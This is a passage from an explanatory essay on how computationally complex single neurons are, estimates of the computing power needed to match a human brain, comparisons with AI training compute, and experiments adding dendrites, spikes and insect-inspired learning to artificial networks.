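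The researchers then trained artificial networks on these inputs and outputs. For every millisecond, a network had to use the recent input spikes to predict the voltage in the cell body and whether the cell would fire. Ordinary networks failed, however wide or deep they were. A temporal convolutional network, which slides the same weights along the input from one moment to the next, succeeded. It needed seven layers of 128 units each, or 896 in total.

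This network scored an AUC of 0.9911, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. This means that, given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, the network assigns a higher spike probability to the one with the spike about 99% of the time. The network also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage.

People sometimes wrongly describe the network's AUC of 0.99 as 99% accuracy. The cell is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a network that always predicted silence would be 99.9% accurate but useless. To turn probabilities into spikes, the researchers chose a cut-off that gave false alarms in 0.2% of silent milliseconds, or about two a second, while the cell itself fires once a second. Some of the false alarms may be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late, which would hardly matter.

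The version in the journal Neuron, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the requirement at five to eight layers. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* reports that Beniaguev had expected three or four, and that most of the networks had about 1,000 units. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, gives 600 to 900 units.

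### The effect of NMDA receptors

Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, one of two kinds of receptor at the simulation's excitatory synapses. Both kinds respond to the neurotransmitter, but AMPA receptors let current in at any voltage, while NMDA receptors also need the surrounding dendrite to be at a raised voltage, because magnesium ions otherwise block their pores. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether its neighbours have been active. NMDA currents also faded much more slowly in the simulation, over about 70 milliseconds compared with 3 for AMPA, so an input could change the effect of another that arrived much later.

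When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate the cell. It scored 0.9913, slightly better than the seven-layer network had scored on the full cell. Without the receptors, inputs no longer strengthened each other in ways that depended on where and when they arrived, and the cell came much closer to adding them up. Synapses on the far end of the apical dendrite now had almost no influence on the cell's spikes. The one-unit network that had imitated the integrate-and-fire neuron still failed, which means other features of the cell also contribute to its complexity.

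A single dendritic branch is fairly simple, even with NMDA receptors. The researchers simulated one branch of a mouse neuron with nine NMDA synapses, and a network with four hidden units could imitate it. One of those units responded most when inputs arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body, so a branch can tell a sequence from its reverse, which a plain sum of the inputs cannot do. The large network was necessary only when many such branches worked together.

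### A model of a model

Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist then at University College London, told Quanta Magazine that the study only compares one model with another. Nobody can yet record all of a living neuron's inputs together with its output, so the network had to learn from a simulation. The simulation may leave out things that real cells do, so the true figure could be higher.

The use of random inputs is a smaller worry, because the network also predicted the cell's responses to inputs very different from those it was trained on. But the large effect of removing NMDA receptors suggests that the layer count depends heavily on how the modellers represented those receptors. Shapira and colleagues point out that it is still uncertain whether all human neurons produce NMDA spikes, the strong local pulses these receptors can generate.

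Despite Lindsay's objection, a single artificial unit is still too simple to model a biological neuron. The simulation draws on decades of measurements, and its model of the dendrites would have to be badly wrong for a simple sum to describe the real cell.

### Smaller networks that do the same job

The number of layers is a much weaker result than the finding that the neuron is complex. London told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between layers and complexity "is not obvious", and that one layer might be enough if it had exponentially more units. Beniaguev and colleagues called their network an upper bound, since they had tried only two kinds of design and a much smaller network might exist. They released their data so that others could look for a smaller one.

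Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found one. They suspected that the temporal convolutional network was large because it was badly suited to the task. A neuron keeps traces of earlier inputs in its voltages and chemical concentrations, whereas the convolutional network has no such memory and must compute the effect of past inputs from a long window of spikes.

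The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, by contrast, has about 20 memory units, each fading at its own learned speed. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates these memories based on their current values and the new input. The spike prediction is a weighted sum of the memories.

A variant called the Branch-ELM first adds up groups of neighbouring inputs, as if they lay on the same branch. The table shows how many parameters each design needed to reach an AUC of about 0.991, the level Beniaguev and colleagues had treated as good enough. The last row shows a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron trained on the same data.

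| Model | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | About 10 million | About 0.991 |
| LSTM, an older type of network with a memory | 266,000 | About 0.991 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | About 0.991 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | Above 0.991 |
| Smaller Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron | 1,280 | 0.9117 |

The data have 1,278 input channels, so even a neuron that only adds up its inputs needs about that many weights. The Branch-ELM has only four to six times as many parameters as that, while the convolutional network has nearly 8,000 times as many. On this measure, most of the cell's apparent complexity came from the convolutional network used to model it.

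The simple neuron still did much worse. Performance dropped significantly when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, so the cell does more than add its inputs. Accurate predictions also required 10 to 20 memory units, whereas simple neuron models usually have one or a few.

The Branch-ELM has an advantage over the other designs because it uses the order of the inputs in the data, where neighbouring inputs usually belong to the same dendritic branch. It performs worse if that order is lost. Building in this information is fair, since a real neuron's wiring also determines which inputs share a branch. The Branch-ELM's success also suggests that inputs on a small stretch of branch mostly just add up, and that the complicated interactions happen afterwards.

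### Human neurons

All of these networks imitated a rat's neuron, and human neurons may be harder to imitate. The review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives an average of 11.6 millimetres of dendrite for a human pyramidal cell in layers 2 and 3, compared with 5.5 millimetres in rodents. Shapira and colleagues report that these human cells can also follow inputs that change 400 to 600 times a second, while the equivalent rat cells reach only 100 to 200.

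A 2024 study by Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the Shapira review, trained convolutional networks of the same width on simulated human and rat neurons. Networks of every depth did worse on the human cells. The researchers attribute this to the human cells' larger, more complex dendritic trees and to NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage.

This is reasonable evidence that human neurons are more complex than rat neurons, since the same kind of network was used to imitate both. It doesn't show how many artificial units it takes to match a human neuron, because the study used convolutional networks, which needed over 1,000 times as many parameters as the Branch-ELM to imitate the rat cell. A network with a better-suited memory might also imitate human neurons with far fewer parameters.

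### Does a neuron use all this complexity?

In Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021), the cognitive scientist Jim Davies drew on the layer count to suggest that many of the brain's neurons are themselves like deep networks. If so, he wrote, the brain can compute much more than people had thought.

That step assumes that anything hard to imitate is also useful. Predicting the exact timing of drips from a leaking tap might take a large network, but the tap isn't solving a problem. Similarly, some detail in a neuron's spikes may be a by-product of its shape and chemistry that no other cell uses. ELSC says future work will have to determine which of these capabilities the brain uses. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Quanta Magazine it was an open question whether more complex units would give AI "an actual computational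 advantage".

The cell and its imitation also differ in what they can learn. Training can adjust every layer of a deep network. In Beniaguev and colleagues' account, a neuron learns only by changing its synapses, which correspond to the first layer of weights, while the later layers represent the cell's fixed electrical behaviour. A neuron that takes seven layers to imitate is therefore much less flexible than a seven-layer network in which every layer can be trained. This difference would be smaller if neurons also learned by changing their dendrites. Spieler and colleagues cite evidence that they do, but researchers still disagree about how much.

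A better measure would be the hardest useful task that one neuron can learn. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed using their network to find synapse strengths that would make a simulated cell recognise handwritten digits or sequences of sounds.

Spieler and colleagues tested the ELM neuron itself on useful tasks. One was Pathfinder, which involves detecting whether a path connects two dots in an image, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. An ELM neuron with 150 memory units reached about 72%. With 25 memory units, slightly more than it needed to imitate the rat cell, it reached 63%, and with 10 it reached 57%. So a model complex enough to reproduce a cortical neuron's spikes can still be poor at a fairly simple visual task. These results don't establish what a real neuron can do, because the researchers trained the model with a form of backpropagation that real neurons probably can't use.

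## How much computing power would it take to match a brain?

A computer that performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second is probably fast enough to do what a human brain does, if someone can write the software. AI companies already have far faster machines. But the estimate depends on how much of a neuron's complexity the computer has to reproduce. If imitating each neuron takes a network of 10 million parameters, the computer would have to be about two million times faster, and even a very large AI data centre would be too slow.

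AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, found published estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second). The estimates differ partly because of uncertainty about the brain and partly because the people who made them were answering different questions.

### Doing the brain's work and copying the brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task that a human brain can. His examples include reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week and turning a description of a complex software problem into working code within an hour. The computer only has to produce the right results, and can work completely differently from the brain. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy and consulted more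 than 30 experts.

Carlsmith's answer is an amount of computing power that would be enough, which may be well above the minimum. He compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one similar bridge exists. If the existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to build one, but a better design might need fewer.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, considered what it would take to scan a particular brain and run a computer model that behaves like the original because it goes through the same internal steps. This is more demanding than matching what a brain can do, just as imitating an old pocket calculator's circuits is more demanding than getting the same sums. For each level of detail, they multiplied the number of things to track by the operations each one needs per update and the number of updates per second.

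| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections between 100 million groups | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity inside cells | 10¹⁵ small pieces of neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolism | 100 chemicals in each of 10¹⁶ small compartments | 10²⁵ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ |

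To simulate the brain's electrical activity, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* allows 1,000 operations per update for each of 10¹⁵ pieces of neurons, and 10,000 updates a second, which makes 10²² operations a second. These figures are very rough. Carlsmith points out that the paper's inputs for simulating spiking neurons multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the published result.

Most of the enormous range in the table comes from how much biological detail each model includes. Participants at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation thought it would probably require a level of detail between spiking neurons and metabolism. This was an informal poll of people interested enough in emulation to attend, so it is weak evidence even about emulation. A machine that only has to perform the same tasks as a brain may need much less detail.

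### Counting what neurons and synapses do

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which is based on a count of the brain's own activity. It assumes that a process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A computer model therefore has to reproduce those signals but can leave out or simplify the rest of the cell's chemistry.

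A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second. These rates are far below the roughly 100 spikes a second used in many earlier estimates, because spikes use a lot of energy. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

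At the low end, the computer uses one operation for each spike that reaches a synapse, adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. At the high end, Carlsmith allows 100 operations. This covers a more detailed model, in which the effect of each spike changes over 20 milliseconds and takes about 40 operations to compute, and leaves some room for processes he may have missed. The total for synapses is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

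The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least 1,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may have to update each neuron 1,000 times a second or more, even when no spikes arrive. A simple spiking model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of charge through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model already includes more detail than the brain's abilities depend on.

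Learning takes additional computing power, though Carlsmith thinks the amount plausibly fits within the same range. He also expects neuromodulators, glial cells and other kinds of signalling to add little, even if they matter a great deal to what the brain can do and artificial networks lack them. Most of them act more slowly than spikes or over wider areas, so a computer can simulate them with relatively few updates.

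Dendrites are harder to account for, but Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that their branching shape limits how much computation they add. Suppose that a neuron has 1,000 inputs, that adding each input takes one operation and that applying a curve to the result takes 10. If the dendrites only pass signals along, the neuron needs 1,010 operations. If the inputs are instead divided among 10 branches of 100 inputs each, and every branch applies its own curve, the branches need 1,100 operations. The cell body needs another 20 to add their results and apply a final curve, for a total of 1,120. The neuron can now do more interesting things with only 11% more arithmetic. Because branches only merge on the way to the cell body, there cannot be more of these extra curves than there are inputs, so the arithmetic can grow by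 a factor of about 11 at most.

This argument assumes that the computer performs an operation for every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate for synapses is much lower because he counts an input only when a spike arrives. If the computer has to update every branch each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, 100 or 1,000 branches could increase the computation per neuron by a similar factor. He thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire.

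### Scaling up from one part

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do, then scale up the machine's computing power to match the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina. Carlsmith (2020) repeats the calculation with a wider choice of multipliers in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a shorter account of the same project. The whole brain is between 1,000 and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, volume, mass or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by this range gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain.

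But Moravec counted only the detection of edges and motion. The retina also anticipates movement, adapts to different light levels and can signal when something expected fails to appear. More recent artificial networks that predict the spikes the retina sends to the brain would need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina. Applying the same multipliers gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence for a high figure, because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

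He also tried the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, needs about 10⁹ operations per picture. People can recognise roughly ten pictures a second, so matching their speed would take about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaling this up requires knowing what share of the visual cortex does the same job as the network, and how much bigger the network would have to be to do it as well as a person.

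Nobody knows how much of the visual cortex does this job, or how much more computing power a network would need to match it fully. Carlsmith's middle guesses are 1% of the visual cortex and 100 times as much computing power. The visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so 10¹² FLOP/s would correspond to between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, and the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other guesses give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. This range agrees well with the estimate from counting neurons and synapses, but Carlsmith describes his guesses as "very made-up", so the agreement adds little support to either estimate.

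### The energy limit

A brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much computing that much power can pay for. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat. For example, a computer erases a bit when it resets a memory cell to zero whatever the cell held before. The minimum energy is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is

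1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Twenty watts is 20 joules a second, so a brain can erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits a second.

Turning this into FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. The limit is 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erases one bit, and about 10²¹ if it erases eight, the size of a low-precision number. Carlsmith puts the limit at about 10¹⁹ for the circuits that computers currently use for multiplication, which erase hundreds of bits per operation.

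These figures describe an ideal computer that does ordinary arithmetic using as much energy as the brain. The brain may work differently, so they don't strictly limit what a machine would need to match it. In theory, a computer can do very complicated calculations while erasing hardly any bits, though this takes more steps and more memory. If the brain did this, reproducing its work with ordinary arithmetic could take more FLOP/s than these figures indicate.

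The brain probably does far less computing than physics would allow. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and neurons use between 10⁵ and 10⁸ times the minimum energy for the information they handle. If the whole brain were that far above the minimum, its 20 watts would power only about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ single-bit operations per second. This rough estimate leaves open how many FLOP each operation equals, but it makes a requirement near 10²¹ FLOP per second look unlikely.

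### Moving information around

The last of Carlsmith's four methods estimates the brain's computing power from the amount of information that neurons pass to one another. Computing units sit idle if they can't exchange results quickly enough, so a well-designed machine balances calculation and communication. The method assumes that this balance is similar in brains and computers.

AI Impacts estimated the brain's computing power using a test that measures how quickly a supercomputer can follow the links in a large random network. It counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one link followed, which gave the brain a speed of between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ links a second. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP for each link they could follow, and applying the same ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

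Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of Nvidia's V100, a chip designed for AI. He thought the brain's capacity was similar or lower, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The two answers differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith checked neither in detail. There is also no particular reason for a brain to have the same balance as a supercomputer, since evolution and engineers work with very different materials.

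### How complex is each neuron?

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10%. These probabilities are his own judgments. He warns that the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample, and may have been more sympathetic to low figures than neuroscientists generally are.

The experts also started from different assumptions. Anthony Zador thought that something like the leaky integrate-and-fire model was probably adequate. Stephen Larson, who works on a computer simulation of a roundworm, thought it was better to plan for the worst case because so much was still unknown. Treating simple models as adequate until someone shows that they fail gives a low estimate of the computing power needed. The estimate is very high if every biological detail counts as necessary until someone shows that it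 isn't, because researchers can't yet measure enough to rule out most details.

A sceptic can make the case for a high figure with the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a simulated rat neuron. Its first layer has 1,278 × 35 × 128 weights, since it looks at 35 milliseconds of 1,278 inputs with 128 units. Each of the other six layers has 128 × 35 × 128. Together they make about 9.2 million, so 10 million parameters is a fair round number. The network uses each weight once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition. For a whole brain, this comes to

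10¹¹ neurons × 10⁷ parameters × 1,000 steps a second × 2 operations = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith did the same calculation. With the smaller network that Spieler and colleagues found, which has about 10⁴ parameters, the total falls to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Both networks imitate a detailed simulation of a neuron, and Carlsmith very loosely estimates that running that simulation for every neuron in the brain would take 10²⁴ FLOP/s. The three figures differ by a factor of up to 500,000, although all are based on models of the same cell.

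The lower total is still 20 times the top of Carlsmith's main range. It may be too high, because a machine may not need to reproduce each neuron's spikes almost to the millisecond, and many neurons are much smaller than the large cortical cell on which the total is based. On the other hand, human cortical neurons seem harder to imitate than those of rats, and both networks imitate a cell whose synapses never change, so neither total includes the computation needed for learning. The smaller network removes most of the evidence for 10²¹, but 10¹⁸ is still a reasonable figure for a cautious sceptic.

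### How do present machines compare?

In 2020, a V100 cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them could reach Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10¹⁷. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that a newer data centre, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak, so the site could in principle perform 7 × 10²⁰. That would match hundreds of brains if each requires 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but only about a third of one brain if it requires 2 × 10²¹.

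By this arithmetic, a single H100 could match a brain if that takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but memory would be a tighter limit. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation with spiking neurons needs 8,000 terabytes, the memory of 100,000 H100s. Izhikevich's brain simulation didn't have room for all the synapse strengths, so it had to regenerate the wiring at every time step. A machine that does the brain's work in a different way might need much less memory, but FLOP/s alone don't determine whether a computer is big enough.

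Comparing speeds also leaves out the computation a machine needs to acquire its abilities. Training a network takes far more computation than using it once. The image network ResNet-152, for example, needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹. A fairer comparison is therefore between the arithmetic used to train a model and the arithmetic a brain performs while a person grows up and learns. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

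Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, based on the hardware and how long the training took. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵. As of September 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 is a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Companies often keep the details of training secret, so newer models may have used more. The table compares GPT-4 and Grok 4 with 32 years of brain activity.

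| Brain's FLOP/s | Operations in 32 years | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith's low end) | 10²² | 2,100 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ (probably enough) | 10²⁴ | 21 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith's high end) | 10²⁶ | A fifth | 5 times as much |
| 2 × 10¹⁸ (10⁴ parameters per neuron) | 2 × 10²⁷ | A hundredth | A quarter |
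| 2 × 10²¹ (10⁷ parameters per neuron) | 2 × 10³⁰ | About 1/100,000 | 1/4,000 |

Grok 4's training used as much computation as a brain performs in 32 years, if the brain runs at 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the brain runs slower than that, at least one AI model has already been trained with more computation than a person's brain performs by age 32. Errors in the training estimates matter much less than uncertainty about how much computation neurons perform. When Epoch AI has to infer a model's training computation from its test scores, for example, the result is typically off by a factor of about two, while the brain estimate could be off by a factor of thousands.

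The comparison is incomplete on both sides. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, although companies also use a lot of computation for experiments beforehand. The count for the brain leaves out the evolution that produced its innate wiring.

### If the hardware is sufficient

If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the right figure, training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as a brain does in 32 years, yet GPT-4 did not match people across most mental tasks. It must then have lacked something else, such as a better learning method, better data or a more suitable structure. This fits Peter Bentley's argument that numbers alone won't produce intelligence. But if the hardware is already sufficient, whoever finds the right algorithm won't have to wait for faster computers.

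If matching a brain took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, no artificial network would have had even a thousandth of the computation that a brain gets, so a network's failures would not show that its algorithm was worse than the brain's. Existing methods might still work with enough hardware, but that hardware would be a long way off.

Judging by recent models, algorithms matter a good deal, however much computing power it would take to match a brain. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked improvements in method that other companies had made. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less computation in training than GPT-4.5.

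Computing power can be of little use without the right program, as the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. Yet by 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations, and Carlsmith did not think a shortage of FLOP/s was the main reason.

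## Does leaving out the biology make artificial networks worse?

Nobody has shown that leaving out the biology limits what artificial networks can do. Researchers have added dendrites, spikes and precise timing to these networks, and most of the benefits so far are in efficiency, such as needing fewer parameters, fewer training examples or less energy. Some of the networks are also more accurate, but usually compared with weak alternatives. No one has demonstrated a gain at the scale of today's leading AI models, though it is fair to object that no one has spent enough to find out.

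### What simple units can build

There is a mathematical reason to think that enough simple units can make up for missing detail. In 1989 George Cybenko proved a version of what mathematicians call the universal approximation theorem, which others soon extended. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose output is

F(x) = v₁f(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂f(w₂·x + b₂) + … + vₙf(wₙ·x + bₙ)

Here x is the list of inputs, and v is the weight on each unit's output. For any continuous function g (one without sudden jumps), any limited range of inputs and any margin of error, however small, some network of this form stays within that margin of g over the whole range. Almost any curve f works, as long as it isn't a polynomial such as x².

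For example, three simple units can reproduce the hump-shaped response of the dendrite that may compute XOR. If s is the total input and r is the rectified linear function, r(s) − 2r(s − 1) + r(s − 2) rises from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, returns to 0 at s = 2 and stays there. With more units, a network can combine many humps of different heights, side by side, to approximate any continuous curve.

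The theorem doesn't limit how many units this takes. If each input has ten levels and the network needs a separate hump for every combination, two inputs take 100 humps and ten inputs take 10 billion. A cortical neuron has thousands of inputs, so imitating one would be impractical if its response were irregular enough to need a hump for every combination. The response is more regular than that, since Spieler and colleagues imitated a simulated rat neuron with only about six parameters per input.

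The theorem also covers only a fixed relation between inputs and output, so a network that imitates a neuron needs either memory or a record of past inputs. Most importantly, the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

Someone can therefore accept the theorem and still think the missing biology matters. Brains might get the same results with less hardware, or their design might make good solutions easier to learn.

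### Adding dendrites

In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2025) built networks whose units represent dendrites and cell bodies. Each dendrite receives 16 of the 784 pixels in a small image and connects to only one cell body, whereas every first-layer unit in an ordinary fully connected network receives all 784. In the most efficient dendritic network, each dendrite's 16 pixels came from a single small patch of the image, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond to part of a scene.

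In the paper's 2024 preprint, this network scored 90.3% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, compared with 89.3% for the best fully connected network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, it scored 57.0%, compared with 49.1%. Dendritic networks that sampled only part of each image could match the best ordinary network using a tenth to a thousandth of its parameters.

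The accuracy gain is less impressive than it looks, because fully connected networks are poor at recognising photographs. For comparison, He, Du and Huang (2026) trained an ordinary 11-layer convolutional network in *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation*, and it scored 84% on CIFAR-10.

The saving in parameters is more convincing, but part of it comes from having fewer connections. When Chavlis and Poirazi gave randomly wired sparse networks the same kind of input, the dendritic networks' advantage shrank but didn't disappear. Having fewer parameters also didn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, because existing software does extra work to keep the missing connections at zero.

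Each dendrite in these networks is still an ordinary artificial unit, so the experiment is evidence that the brain's wiring plan is useful, but not that artificial networks need a more complicated neuron.

He and colleagues built networks from simulated mouse neurons with realistic branches and compared them with ordinary networks that had the same layers. Both kinds scored about 98.4% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and about 53% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The detailed networks were more accurate on images altered to fool a different network. Under a strong attack of this kind, they led by about 5 percentage points on digits and 4 on photographs.

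The similar accuracy is largely a result of how the neurons worked. Their branches weakened and delayed signals but lacked the ion channels that let real dendrites produce their own pulses. Under steady input, the voltage in the cell body of such a neuron is the sum, over all its synapses, of

w × g × R × f(V)

where w is the synapse's strength, g is a fixed scaling factor, R depends on where the synapse sits and V is the voltage of the sending neuron. Multiplying w, g and R gives one number per connection, which is just an ordinary weight. An ordinary network can therefore absorb the effect of position into its weights, at least when the input is steady. The experiment doesn't show whether active dendrites would do better.

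In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, Iyer and colleagues (2022) trained a network with a simplified form of active dendrites to learn several tasks at once by trial and error. Their three-layer network far outperformed an ordinary three-layer network with 500,000 more parameters. They concluded that, in this setting, a larger ordinary network cannot approximate a pyramidal neuron.

The experiment is better evidence that training fails to find suitable weights than that none exist, so that conclusion goes too far if it rules them out. When tasks share weights, training on one task may raise a weight that training on another lowers, and adding units didn't solve this problem. Dendrites may therefore make some things easier to learn even if they don't expand what a network can compute.

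Dendrites may also solve problems that computers don't have. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* points out that dendrites provide a large surface for synapses in a small space. An ordinary chip doesn't have to fit thousands of synapses onto a cell.

### A moth that reads digits

A hawk moth can learn a new smell from about eight to ten samples, far fewer than artificial networks usually need. In *Putting a bug in ML*, Delahunt and Kutz (2018) modelled the circuit responsible for this learning and trained the model to recognise handwritten digits.

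In the moth, a structure called the antennal lobe sharpens the signal from the antennae and passes it to the mushroom body. Only a small share of the mushroom body's 4,000 or so main cells respond to any one smell, and these cells connect to a few output neurons. When the moth tastes sugar, a neuron releases octopamine, a neuromodulator that makes the antennal lobe more active. Connections between active cells then grow according to Hebb's rule:

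change in weight = growth rate × activity of sending cell × activity of receiving cell

The model, MothNet, uses this rule instead of backpropagation. Delahunt and Kutz replaced the smells with the brightness of 85 pixels from shrunken MNIST digits and gave each of ten output neurons a digit to learn. With 1 to 10 examples of each digit, MothNet typically identified 70% to 80% of new digits. With fewer than ten, it did substantially better than several standard methods, including a small neural network. But its average accuracy levelled off at about 75%, and the other methods overtook it somewhere between 30 and 100 examples per digit.

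MothNet also had help that the other methods lacked. The researchers interpreted its outputs using each output neuron's average response to 150 labelled digits, the same ones they used to measure its accuracy. They report similar accuracy on separate digits, but a learner with one example of each digit would not normally have 150 more. When they instead took the output neuron with the strongest response as the answer, MothNet beat the ordinary network only with a single example per digit and roughly tied with it with more examples.

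This simpler method scored 31% on 20 unfamiliar handwritten characters, with one example of each. Two artificial networks scored 58% and 61%, though they had first trained on 24,000 images of other characters.

MothNet's results also suggest that some biological details matter much more than others. Delahunt and Kutz expected the noise in the moth's antennal lobe to help, since engineers sometimes add noise to training data for the same purpose, but changing the amount of noise made no difference. The sparse activity in the mushroom body did matter, and accuracy was highest when 5% to 20% of its cells responded to an image.

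### Adding spikes

The main reason to build networks that spike is to save energy. A unit that receives no spike has nothing to calculate, and when a spike arrives, the unit only has to add a weight instead of multiplying. Training is harder, because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change whether a unit spikes, so the gradient that backpropagation needs is usually zero. Researchers get around this with a "surrogate gradient", which keeps the all-or-nothing spikes when the network runs forward but treats the threshold as a smooth slope when the errors are calculated.

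Spiking networks work well for images. According to *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), one called QKFormer has passed 85% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. But *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports that spiking language models trained from scratch have struggled to match ordinary ones.

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) trained three kinds of language model on the same text to measure how much spiking worsens performance. They compared a transformer, the standard design, which uses attention; RWKV, which carries a running memory forward instead; and a spiking version of RWKV. The table shows each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better.

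| Training computation (FLOP) | Transformer | RWKV | Spiking RWKV | Extra loss from spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 0.338 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 | 0.305 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 | 0.266 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 | 0.225 |

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An extra loss of 0.225 therefore means that ordinary RWKV gave the right token about 1.25 (e^0.225) times as much probability on average (geometric mean). With the smallest amount of training, the factor was 1.4.

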